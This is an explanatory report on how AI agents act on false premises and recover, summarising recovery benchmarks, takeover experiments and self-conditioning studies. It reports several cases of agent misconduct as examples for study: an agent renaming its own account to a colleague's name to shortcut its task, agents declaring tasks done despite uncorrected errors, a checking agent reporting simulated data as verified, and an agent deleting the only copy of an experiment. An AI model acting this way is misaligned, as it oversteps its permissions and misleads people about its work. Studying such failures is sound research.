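# Training AI agents to recover after acting on a false premise

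## What does it mean for an agent to act on a false premise, and to recover?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A language agent uses such a model to do tasks. The model writes the next action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text or a screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches its step limit. These agents write and test software, fill in web forms and handle office work, and one task can take hundreds of steps.

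Each step an agent takes builds on the ones before it, so if the agent gets something wrong early and does not find out, it bases the rest of its work on the mistake.

### The loop and what it leaves behind

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model reads, runs the model's actions and keeps the records. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical agent, in which the model reads the history of the run and the current observation at every step, then writes a response that contains the next action. The action may be an operating system command, Python code or a web browser operation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned.

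The model does not usually change during a run, so its information about the task so far comes from the history, much of which it wrote itself. The environment has its own state, made up of files, databases and user accounts. Actions make lasting changes to that state, and an observation shows only part of it. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop computers, notes that most harnesses keep only the latest screenshots in view, 20 of them in the study's own tests. A screenshot that would expose a mistake can therefore drop out of the history while the effect of the mistake remains on the machine.

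### A run that waited for 81 turns

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, built around a fictional software company. It has working office software, including a chat program, and language models play the colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the benchmark's released trajectories from its log.

The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat program. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, the agent had copied nothing and the account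 still had the wrong name.

Xu and colleagues briefly mention what appears to be the same episode, though in their version the agent renamed another user. They class it as self-deception because the agent could not find the right person and invented a shortcut past the hard part of the task. The agent dates from the early days of such benchmarks, so the run is useful as an illustration but not as a measure of what agents do now.

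This is a good illustration because the waiting was sensible. Someone who has asked a colleague a question and needs the answer before doing anything else may well wait. The mistake was believing that the question had reached Alex Turner. In this report, a false premise is a wrong belief about the task or the world that the agent has adopted and on which its later actions depend. "Belief" means that the agent's reasoning and actions treat something as true, without any claim about an inner life.

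### Slips that show and premises that stay hidden

If the same agent had mistyped the command that copies the repository, the next thing the model read would have been an error message, and the agent could have corrected the command. A chat program returns no error when the agent sends a message to the wrong colleague.

Hu and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions. Errors of execution, such as a click that misses, become visible in the next observation, but errors of planning or perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity, can go unnoticed in the history for a long time. In 619 failed runs by six agents, including the 2026 models GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 78.1% of the errors surfaced three or more steps after the step that caused them, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run, a user wanted his usual order from a restaurant chain.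 The model Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and reported at step 43 that it had completed the task. All of these runs failed, so the figures leave out mistakes that agents corrected in time and don't describe agents' errors in general.

One experiment avoids part of that problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of software between agents and their tools and corrupted one tool result per trial. The tool returned either an explicit error or a correctly formatted but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected wrong values. After subtracting that baseline from both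 figures, the rate for wrong values is about half the rate for error messages. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the faults came from the tools, not from the agents' own decisions. Still, as in the chat run, agents responded much more reliably to being told that something had failed than to inconsistent content.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) sorts the failures of agents on long tasks into seven categories, one of which, "false assumption", is close to acting on a false premise. It occurs when an agent treats assumptions, rules of thumb or patterns from prior experience as universally true without checking that they hold in the current task. For example, a database agent assumes that every table has a column called "created_at" and keeps writing queries that use it. A robot told to put a block in the mismatching bowl puts a red block in the red bowl because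 the usual task is to match colors. An agent can also make false assumptions about the run itself, such as which folder it is in or how far it has got.

The chat run fits that definition only loosely. The agent's wrong belief came from its own action a few turns earlier, and two related categories describe the run about as well. One covers an agent that fails to register what has or has not changed in its environment. The other covers early mistakes that persist in the history and distort later steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues allow a failed run to fall under several categories. For recovery, where a false belief came from matters less than the fact that later steps depend on it, so "false premise" here covers all these cases.

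Hu and colleagues define the root-cause step of a failed run as the earliest wrong action that the agent never undoes and before which the task could still have succeeded. In the chat run, this seems to be the renaming. Wang, Wen and colleagues also trace the error to the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory.

### Four parts of recovery

Recovery means completing the task after a wrong step, either by repairing the step's effects or by working around them. It has four parts, and an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next.

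- Noticing. Something contradicts the premise, and the agent treats it as a problem. In the chat run the evidence appeared twice in what the environment returned. The agent did nothing with it.
- Finding the source. An agent that grew uneasy about the silence might decide that Alex was busy and send a reminder to the same wrong person. It would have to work back from the missing reply to the recipient of the message, and from there to the renamed account.
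- Repairing the effects. The agent had made two changes outside itself, an account with a false name and a stray message in a colleague's chat. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would not have undone the renaming.
- Continuing. The agent still had to reach the real Alex Turner, copy the repository and start the server.

The run lacked all four. Strictly, it is evidence only about noticing, because the agent never noticed and so had no chance to show whether it could do the rest.

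Other evidence suggests that an agent can manage one part of recovery without the others. Kraishan compared three "reasoning" models, which deliberate at length before they act, with sibling models from the same families that do not. After a fault, the reasoning models noticed the problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to judge reasoning models in general, but they are enough to show that doing something different and knowing what went wrong are separate achievements. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a related pattern when they had a language model annotate 95 other failed runs. Agents that responded to trouble typically made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in another form.

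An agent can also finish a task without fully recovering. If the agent had given up on Alex and got the repository's location from somebody else, a check that looked only for a copied repository and a running server would have passed the run, even though the administrator's account was still named "Alex Turner". Kraishan counts a trial as recovered if the environment ends in the state that the same model reached in a run without a fault, and an agent can meet that standard without noticing anything wrong. Hu and colleagues score awareness of the error and completion of the task separately. Comparing recovery rates across studies therefore requires some care.

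### How training could matter

In machine learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action. Hu and colleagues write it as $\pi(a_i \mid l, o_i, H_{i-1})$, the probability of action $a_i$ at step $i$ given the instruction $l$, the current observation $o_i$ and the history $H_{i-1}$. For a language agent, the policy is essentially the model, and training shifts the probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two sources of feedback for training: expert demonstrations of the task, used in imitation learning, and rewards the agent receives when it acts, used in reinforcement learning.

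The simplest kind of imitation is behaviour cloning. The trainer collects trajectories from an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, and trains the new model to reproduce the expert's action at each step. In symbols, training lowers the average of

$$-\log \pi(a^*_i \mid l, o^*_i, H^*_{i-1}),$$

where the stars mark what the expert did and saw. The quantity is small when the model gives the expert's action a high probability. People who train language models call the procedure supervised fine-tuning, and when the examples are an expert's trajectories the two are the same thing. The star on the history is the one to watch. The model practises only in situations that the expert reached, and an expert who never renames an account never shows what to do once the account has the wrong name.

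In reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail check, the agent attempts the task itself many times, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. A program checks each result, such as whether the repository exists or the server responds, and training makes the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. But the check gives a single pass or fail for the whole trajectory, so when an attempt fails, training discourages the renaming and the 81 turns of waiting equally, and it cannot reinforce recovery if no attempt recovers.

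On-policy distillation combines elements of each approach. The model being trained, called the student, generates its own actions and encounters the situations they lead to. A stronger or better-informed model, called the teacher, then scores each token (a word or piece of a word) the student produced by how likely the teacher would have been to produce it at that point. The student gets detailed correction where it needs it, provided that the teacher can choose good actions in situations the student's mistakes have already made worse.

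Covariate shift underlies the differences between these methods. It is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained agent brings about by its own actions. A cloned agent starts a task in situations like those it was trained on, but one wrong action takes it to an off-distribution state, one the expert rarely or never reached. Its training gives little guidance there, so another mistake may be more likely. Imitation-learning theory describes how fast such errors can compound as tasks get longer.

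This suggests that agents like the one that waited may fail to recover because their training never showed them such situations. Published training data make this plausible. Hu and colleagues compare seven earlier training sets for agents that operate computers and phones. Four contain only perfect trajectories. Of the three with errors, one includes explicit corrections, each of which directly follows a single planted mistake, in trajectories that average 3.8 steps. An agent trained on such data would hardly ever see a mistake go unnoticed for 17 steps and then get repaired. The comparison comes from a team presenting its own recovery dataset. It also covers only public data, so it doesn't show what the large AI companies train on.

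A lack of training examples may not fully explain why agents fail to recover. Language models have been trained on many texts in which people discover and correct mistakes, so they are unlikely to lack the concept of a correction. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also encounter their own errors during training. Another possible cause is that a model gives its own earlier statements more weight than the evidence against them. If missing examples are the cause, training that supplies them should make agents better at noticing and repairing mistakes, including mistakes that the examples did not contain. But if the cause is how the model weighs its earlier statements, agents could learn to imitate recovery while still relying on the false premise.

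## How often do agents recover from their own mistakes?

Agents correct many small errors within two or three steps. Mistakes that take the whole task in the wrong direction are harder to recover from. In most of the tests described here, agents finished the task less than a third of the time after such a mistake. The exact figure depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers counted and what they accepted as a repair.

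### First mistakes marked by people

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, Google DeepMind and two universities, collected 2,518 agent runs for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They released part of the collection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The full collection has 1,851 runs from Terminal-Bench, where agents do tasks at a Linux command line, 565 from SWE-bench, where they resolve reported problems in real software projects, and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The paper calls the command-line tasks "computer use", although the agents read text, not screenshots. Most of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

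Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent made a commitment rather than just looking around, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led the task away from a solution. The annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. The first mistake is not necessarily a root-cause step, because the agent may undo it later.

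The annotators marked a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and in 30.5% of those the agent solved the task anyway. A language model then read the agent's reasoning after each first mistake and found no acknowledgement of a problem in 38.5% of the runs. When agents did acknowledge a problem, it was usually after the environment had returned an error message. Without an error message, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

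In 72.6% of the runs, the agent carried on with new actions or declared the task done without correcting the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on the "failure signature" of long tasks. Each part is common, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs. Since 69.5% of the runs failed and the agent stayed unaware in 38.5%, it must have noticed something and still failed in at least 31%.

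First mistakes also differ in kind from later ones. When a language model sorted the mistakes into categories, errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of the total. So a run tends to go wrong first through poor reasoning or planning, and the faulty actions come afterwards. The end of a run may show little sign of the problem, since the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs.

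The first mistake in a failed run is hard to find, even with access to the whole record. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the step where it occurred. The best exact-match score was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on command-line tasks. Scout, a small model trained for this purpose, did better.

These figures cover only runs whose outcome depended on one identifiable mistake. In 588 runs, 43% of all the failures, the annotators could not mark any single step as the mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. It makes little sense to ask whether the agent recovered in these runs, and the 30.5% figure excludes them.

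### Does one wrong step make the next one wrong?

Rahman and colleagues had labels for every step in the software and command-line runs, so they could check what followed a mistake. On software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In both settings, a step was more than ten times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

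Mistakes are 11 to 14 times as likely after an earlier mistake, but this is a correlation. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce it without any mistake causing another.

Suppose that a wrong step never affects the next one. In nine runs out of ten the task suits the agent, and each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. In the tenth run the task is too hard, and each step has a 50% chance of being wrong. All runs are equally long. Only about 5.3% of the correct steps then come from hard runs, but 84.7% of the wrong steps do. Someone who sees a wrong step is probably looking at a hard run and should expect more errors for that reason alone:

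$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{last step correct}) \approx 0.947 \times 0.01 + 0.053 \times 0.50 \approx 3.6\%$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{last step wrong}) \approx 0.153 \times 0.01 + 0.847 \times 0.50 \approx 42.5\%$$

The ratio is about 12, close to the measured one, in an invented world where errors do not spread at all.

The way people label steps can also raise the ratio. If an agent runs the same failing command four times, annotators may mark four wrong steps in a row, although the agent had only one wrong idea.

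Rahman and colleagues provide some more direct evidence that errors lead to more errors. They had a language model classify each mistake as a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This is consistent with agents building on their mistakes, but it relies on a model's judgment of what caused each error, and a second model agreed with the classification only moderately well (kappa 0.64). To measure the effect properly, researchers have to change the errors in an agent's history while keeping the task the same.

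### Why software agents recovered more often

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the command-line tasks. Yet the software agents seemed to notice their mistakes less often than the command-line agents, which usually did notice. In 76% of the software runs, the judging model found no sign that the agent had noticed its mistake.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each environment gives. A software project comes with tests. If an edit breaks something, a test fails and the output shows where, and the test passes once the agent has fixed the problem. An agent can respond to a failing test by editing the code again without stating that its earlier edit was wrong. At the command line, an agent may realise that something is wrong but have nothing to check a repair against.

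I think of the comparison as suggestive only.

The two sets of tasks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in feedback, and their runs used partly different harnesses. One harness in the software set, OpenHands, does not record the agent's reasoning, so some of those agents may have been more aware than they appeared. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional".

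In the same data, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at nearly the same rate as agents that did not within each kind of task, with a gap of no more than two percentage points. Across all tasks combined, agents that noticed recovered less often, because most of the noticing happened on command-line tasks, where agents rarely recovered whether they noticed or not.

### Putting agents back into their failed runs

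A finished run shows only what an agent did once. Hu and colleagues built CUA-Recovery-Test, which returns an agent to a point after its mistake and lets it continue. They joined short desktop tasks, typically three at a time, into longer workflows in which a result from one task feeds into the next. They knew the correct value at every stage, so they could trace a failure to the step that caused it. From 619 failed runs, they produced 2,250 states across 100 workflows.

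To prepare a state, the researchers repair any unrelated earlier mistakes and replay the recorded actions to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. The agent that made the mistake then takes over. It receives the recorded history as its own, gets no warning, and can take up to 100 more steps. A language model judges whether the agent's first few pieces of reasoning refer to a problem in the earlier work. The agent counts as completing the task if at least one of three attempts meets every requirement.

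Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness rate, 44.0%, at five steps after the root cause. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, 25.5%, at 20 steps. The table shows each agent's range over the six takeover points, next to its score on MyPCBench, the benchmark that supplied the original short tasks. For all completion figures, agents were allowed three tries.

| Agent | Completed from a clean start | Noticed the mistake after takeover | Completed after takeover |
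|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% |

An agent's skill at the original tasks does not predict how often it notices its mistakes. OpenCUA-72B could complete very few of those tasks, yet it questioned its earlier work more often than Kimi-K3 at most takeover points. Completion rates also understate the agents' progress. GPT 5.5 met between 55% and 69% of the weighted requirements after takeover, so it often did much of the job but missed something.

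The drop from 85.0% to 25.5% overstates how much a mistake hurts GPT 5.5's performance. The workflows are several times as long as the original tasks, and every state comes from a workflow that the agent had already failed, so the test over-represents work that the agent finds hard. A fairer comparison would be to start the same agent on the same workflow just before the root-cause step.

The awareness figures need similar caution. Hu and colleagues excluded any takeover point that fell after the mistake had become evident in the original run. The median delay before such evidence appeared was 17 steps, and in 60% of the failures where they could date it, it appeared only at the last step. The test therefore measures whether an agent suspects a mistake before it becomes evident. An agent that found the problem ten steps after taking over would count as unaware.

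Awareness sometimes rose at later takeover points while completion fell. When the takeover point moved from 20 to 25 steps, GPT 5.5 noticed a problem more often (16.2% to 21.0%) but completed fewer tasks (25.5% to 18.9%). Hu and colleagues suggest that by then the damage is easier to see, but the screenshot of the original mistake is no longer among the 20 the agent can view, which would make the source harder to find. The data can't confirm this because GPT 5.5 accounts for only 69 of the 2,250 states, about a dozen per takeover point, and each point contains a different selection of failures.

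*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design on shorter tasks and found much higher rates. Its 1,216 cases come from the failures of 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The best agents completed about 55% of the tasks when they took over immediately after the mistake, but only about a third when they took over five steps later. Awareness reached 65.4%. The higher rates may be due partly to the shorter tasks and partly to the shared pool of failures, since an agent could inherit a mistake on a task it would normally have completed.

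### Noticing helps only a little

Hu and colleagues also divided the takeover runs by whether the agent noticed the mistake. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed when the agent noticed and 12.2% when it didn't. All six did better when they noticed, by 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points. This small advantage may not come from noticing, since mistakes that are easier to spot may also be easier to fix. Agents that recognised a problem often left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

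Those pass rates are not comparable with the completion rates in the table, because Hu and colleagues graded them differently. To compare aware and unaware runs, they used a program that checked the final state of each run. For the table, they had a language model check the requirements instead. The program passed more than 31% of one agent's runs in both groups, yet no agent's completion rate in three tries exceeded 25.5% when the language model graded. The two methods must disagree, because the best of three attempts cannot be worse than the average attempt. The choice of grader alone therefore shifts the recovery rate noticeably.

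### What each study counts as recovery

Counting individual errors gives the most favourable numbers. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, including successful ones. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them. The researchers count an error as recovered once the agent removes the immediate obstacle, even if it doesn't finish the task. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that.

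By this measure, agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The gap was similar when Duan and colleagues compared the two models on the same tasks. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent got past the problem in the course of its work without giving any identifiable sign that it had recognised the error.

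Agents completed the task in only 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error. They completed it in 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none, and in 18.0% where they recovered from only some. One remaining error can be enough to make a task fail. The counting rule also favours agents that repeat errors they have fixed, because each repeat counts as a new error. An agent that types into the wrong field four times and corrects itself each time is credited with four recoveries.

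A study that measures only task success can overstate recovery, because an agent can complete the task without repairing the damage it caused. Of the runs that Rahman and colleagues counted as solved, 3 to 14 included an irreversible destructive action, depending on the judge. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) set a stricter standard for recovery in *SecondChance*. They took 129 errors from successful and failed runs by ten models and had 12 models continue from the state just after each error. The tasks involve customer service with a simulated user, series of requests to software tools, and everyday apps such as payment apps. A typical error is turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. For a complete recovery, the agent must correct that error and finish the task. In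 customer service, it must also follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

Their results depend heavily on what counts as recovery. In the everyday apps, agents passed the ordinary task check in 84 continuations, but the original error remained in 40 of them. Some of those 40 left a duplicate payment uncorrected.

| Study | Which mistakes | What counts as recovery | Result |
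|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Individual errors in successful and failed runs | The immediate problem is gone | 54.8% on desktop tasks, 32.8% on web tasks |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake that leads a run off course | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
| Bu and colleagues | Mistakes from failed runs, 0 to 5 steps later | The agent completes the task after takeover | About 55% at best, falling to about a third |
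| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own mistakes from failed runs, 0 to 25 steps later | One of three tries meets every requirement | 25.5% at best |
| Dokme and colleagues | Errors that changed stored data, from successful and failed runs | The agent corrects the error, completes the task and meets the other conditions | 16% for the best model without help |

The definitions cannot account for the whole spread in recovery rates, because the tasks and models differ too. But the order of the rates is what we would expect from the definitions, since rates are highest where a misplaced click counts as a mistake and getting past it counts as recovery.

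The measured recovery rate also depends on which mistakes a test includes. Hu and colleagues and Bu and colleagues both start from failed runs, so their tests leave out mistakes that agents repaired in time. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and repairs 55 of them as it works. A test built from its failures draws on the other 45. If the agent repairs 20% of those on a second attempt, the measured recovery rate is 20%, even though the agent repaired 55% of its mistakes the first time. Such tests are well suited to studying the mistakes that ruin tasks, but they don't measure the share of all mistakes that agents repair.

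### Results on a newer model

The newest model in these studies is GPT-6.1-sol, which Dokme and colleagues tested on the customer-service and software-tool tasks. Without help, it fully recovered from 16% of the errors, compared with 3% for the next best model. It told the user about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6% unless it had a repair plan.

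Much of that lead may reflect the choice of competitors. Ten of the other eleven models have open weights, and most of those are fairly small. The eleventh is a small model from OpenAI. GPT-6.1-sol may also be able to do better than 16%, since Dokme and colleagues ran it with low reasoning effort. Most of the errors it had to recover from were made by the open models, whereas Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own failures.

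Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of the 129 errors could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to correct, and could not settle the other 57. GPT-6.1-sol's recovery rate without help was 16% across all the errors, but 32% across those with a demonstrated fix.

Dokme and colleagues also varied how much they told the models about an error. A model received either one sentence saying that an earlier action had been a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a plan for repairing it. GPT-6.1-sol's rate of complete recovery was 16% without help, 15% with the warning, 16% with the location and 27% with the plan. On the customer-service tasks alone, its rate rose from 21% without help to 24%, 29% and 34%, respectively. The other 11 models corrected no customer-service errors until they received a plan.

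In the other tests, agents were often unaware of the error. Here, warning them about it made little difference, and even with a plan they often failed to recover. No model in any condition recovered from 12 of the 57 errors that had a demonstrated fix.

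## Why does an agent keep building on its own wrong step?

An agent that carries on after a mistake may have had no better option. The mistake may have made the task impossible, or the agent may have no evidence that anything is wrong. If the agent could have recovered and had evidence of the mistake, the cause is more likely to be how the model responds to errors in its history or treats its own output. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly on small open models.

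### Is the task already lost?

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "go to desk 1" to do jobs such as heating an egg. The simulator knows where everything is, so a program can compute the shortest way to finish the task from any point. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, used such a program, which they call an oracle, to find the decisive mistakes in failed runs. If $L(s_t)$ is the number of turns that the shortest solution needs from state $s_t$, the action at turn $t$ is a "pivotal mistake" when

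$$L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t).$$

In other words, the agent is further from finishing after the action than before it. $L$ is infinite if the action makes the task impossible. An unhelpful action that leaves the distance unchanged does not count.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of the failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. In the other 39, the agent never moved away from the goal but did not reach it within the 30-turn limit. In this model and two larger ones from the same family, the first pivotal mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12. The agents then used 18 to 21 more turns on average without recovering.

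He and colleagues replayed each of the 72 runs up to the mistake, changed one thing, and let Qwen3-8B continue.

| What the researchers changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% |
| The model chose again at the mistaken turn | 6.9% |
| The oracle chose one action at a later turn | 17.2% |
| The oracle corrected the mistake | 59.0% |
| The mistake stayed, and the oracle chose the next two actions | 58.3% |

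Most of these tasks were still recoverable after the mistake. Two good actions taken with the mistake still in place helped about as much as undoing it. Letting the model choose again did not help, because it typically gave the mistaken action a probability of 99.9%.

The oracle knows things the agent does not, such as which cupboard holds the egg, so its two actions may have supplied missing information. But a model trained to recover usually did so without the oracle. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, using a method that a later section describes, and started it just after the same 72 mistakes. It completed the task in 72.7% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for the untrained model. In one run, the agent had picked up a tomato when the task called for an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the trained model put the tomato down and went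 to get the egg.

After a mistake, agents in the ALFWorld household usually had something left to try, because they could put things back. Dokme and colleagues showed that some errors in other environments are impossible to correct, which may leave an agent with no useful action to take.

### Is the evidence missing?

ALFWorld reports what the agent has picked up, so the agent with the tomato had the information it needed to notice its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for similar evidence in their 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. Most of the tasks were questions that required research or calculation. For each run, the language model Claude read the full record, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and looked for anything before the end of the run that contradicted that error.

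It found contrary evidence in 68 of the 95 runs, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. For example, an agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

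Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. The sample again contains only failed runs, so it understates how well agents recover.

The annotations may also be unreliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not have people check how reliably Claude applied the categories, and contradictions are easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed. People had previously marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so perfect agreement was not the goal. The count also overstates how much chance some agents had to react. In about half of the 29 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge,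 and the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Even with these reservations, missing evidence cannot explain most of these failures. It may explain a larger share in other kinds of tasks. A research agent reads a lot of text that could contradict its mistake, but a desktop agent that copies the wrong number into a spreadsheet gets no error message, and the mistake may stay hidden until the end of the run.

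The multi-agent runs also show that the agent ignoring the evidence is not always the one that made the mistake. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. How a model treats its own output can therefore explain only part of the problem.

### Do errors in the history cause new errors?

Rahman and colleagues found that wrong steps cluster, but this did not show that one error causes another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by changing the errors in a model's history while keeping the same very simple task.

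The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets a word, adds that word's number to a running total, and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct answers to "apple", "chair", "apple" are 12, 7 and 19. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge.

Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D(k_t),$$

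where $S_t$ is the total the model reports at turn $t$, $k_t$ is the word and $D(k_t)$ is its number. The previous total $S_{t-1}$ does not have to be right. If the model answers 12, 8 and 20, only the second answer counts as wrong, because 8 + 12 is 20. One early slip therefore does not automatically make all the later turns wrong.

The researchers gave the model an artificial history in its usual format, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. Any further loss when the history contained wrong answers came from those errors. Accuracy fell consistently as the share of wrong answers rose. This is self-conditioning, in which a model makes errors more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues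 suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Larger models performed better in long conversations. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, so size did not prevent self-conditioning.

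Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking models without that training to reason step by step did not have the same effect. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and this task did not require it to, because the earlier messages still listed all the words. The harness also removed the models' past reasoning from the history, so the experiment does not show whether the training or the missing text protected them.

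Limiting Gemma3 12B's context to the most recent turns also kept it accurate for longer. That works here because the next answer depends only on the last total, but an agent on a real task may need something it read 50 steps ago. Telling models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking soon filled their context. The thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while they checked.

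### Carrying the same error forward

Under this experiment's scoring rule, a model passes if it adds correctly to a wrong total. An agent acting on a false premise does much the same thing, building on one old error that it never revisits, whereas self-conditioning is about new errors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the effect of an old error directly. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a long list of records and began each reply with the number of records so far. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, each later message to the model began with the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every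 time. Without the correct count, it did not recount the records.

Small models that use tools can also repeat a call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces this repetition to the exact wording of the failed call. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 13.22, making it about 550,000 times less likely, and no model then ranked the same call as its most likely next action. When the same call had failed twice, the tendency to repeat it grew by 3.33 on the same scale, a factor of about 28. The agents had the information that the call had failed, but the presence of its text had a stronger effect on their next action.

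Reasoning before acting can counter some of this, if it is about the current situation. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), models chose a command after reading a fixed history, and the researchers varied the text just before the command. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own reasoning there, the rate of rule violations fell from 49% to 6%. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect, and an accurate table of the current state lowered the rate only to 32%. Serval's model needed only to be told the right count, but here being told the state helped much less than working it out, perhaps because the model also had to see what the state implied for its next command.

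The importance of self-conditioning is harder to judge in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but agents can do that for other reasons. The highest estimate, 48%, was for ALFWorld. In the replays by He and colleagues, ALFWorld agents could see only their last five turns, and they still failed to recover after the pivotal mistake had left their history. This is some evidence against self-conditioning, although newer wrong actions may have taken the mistake's place.

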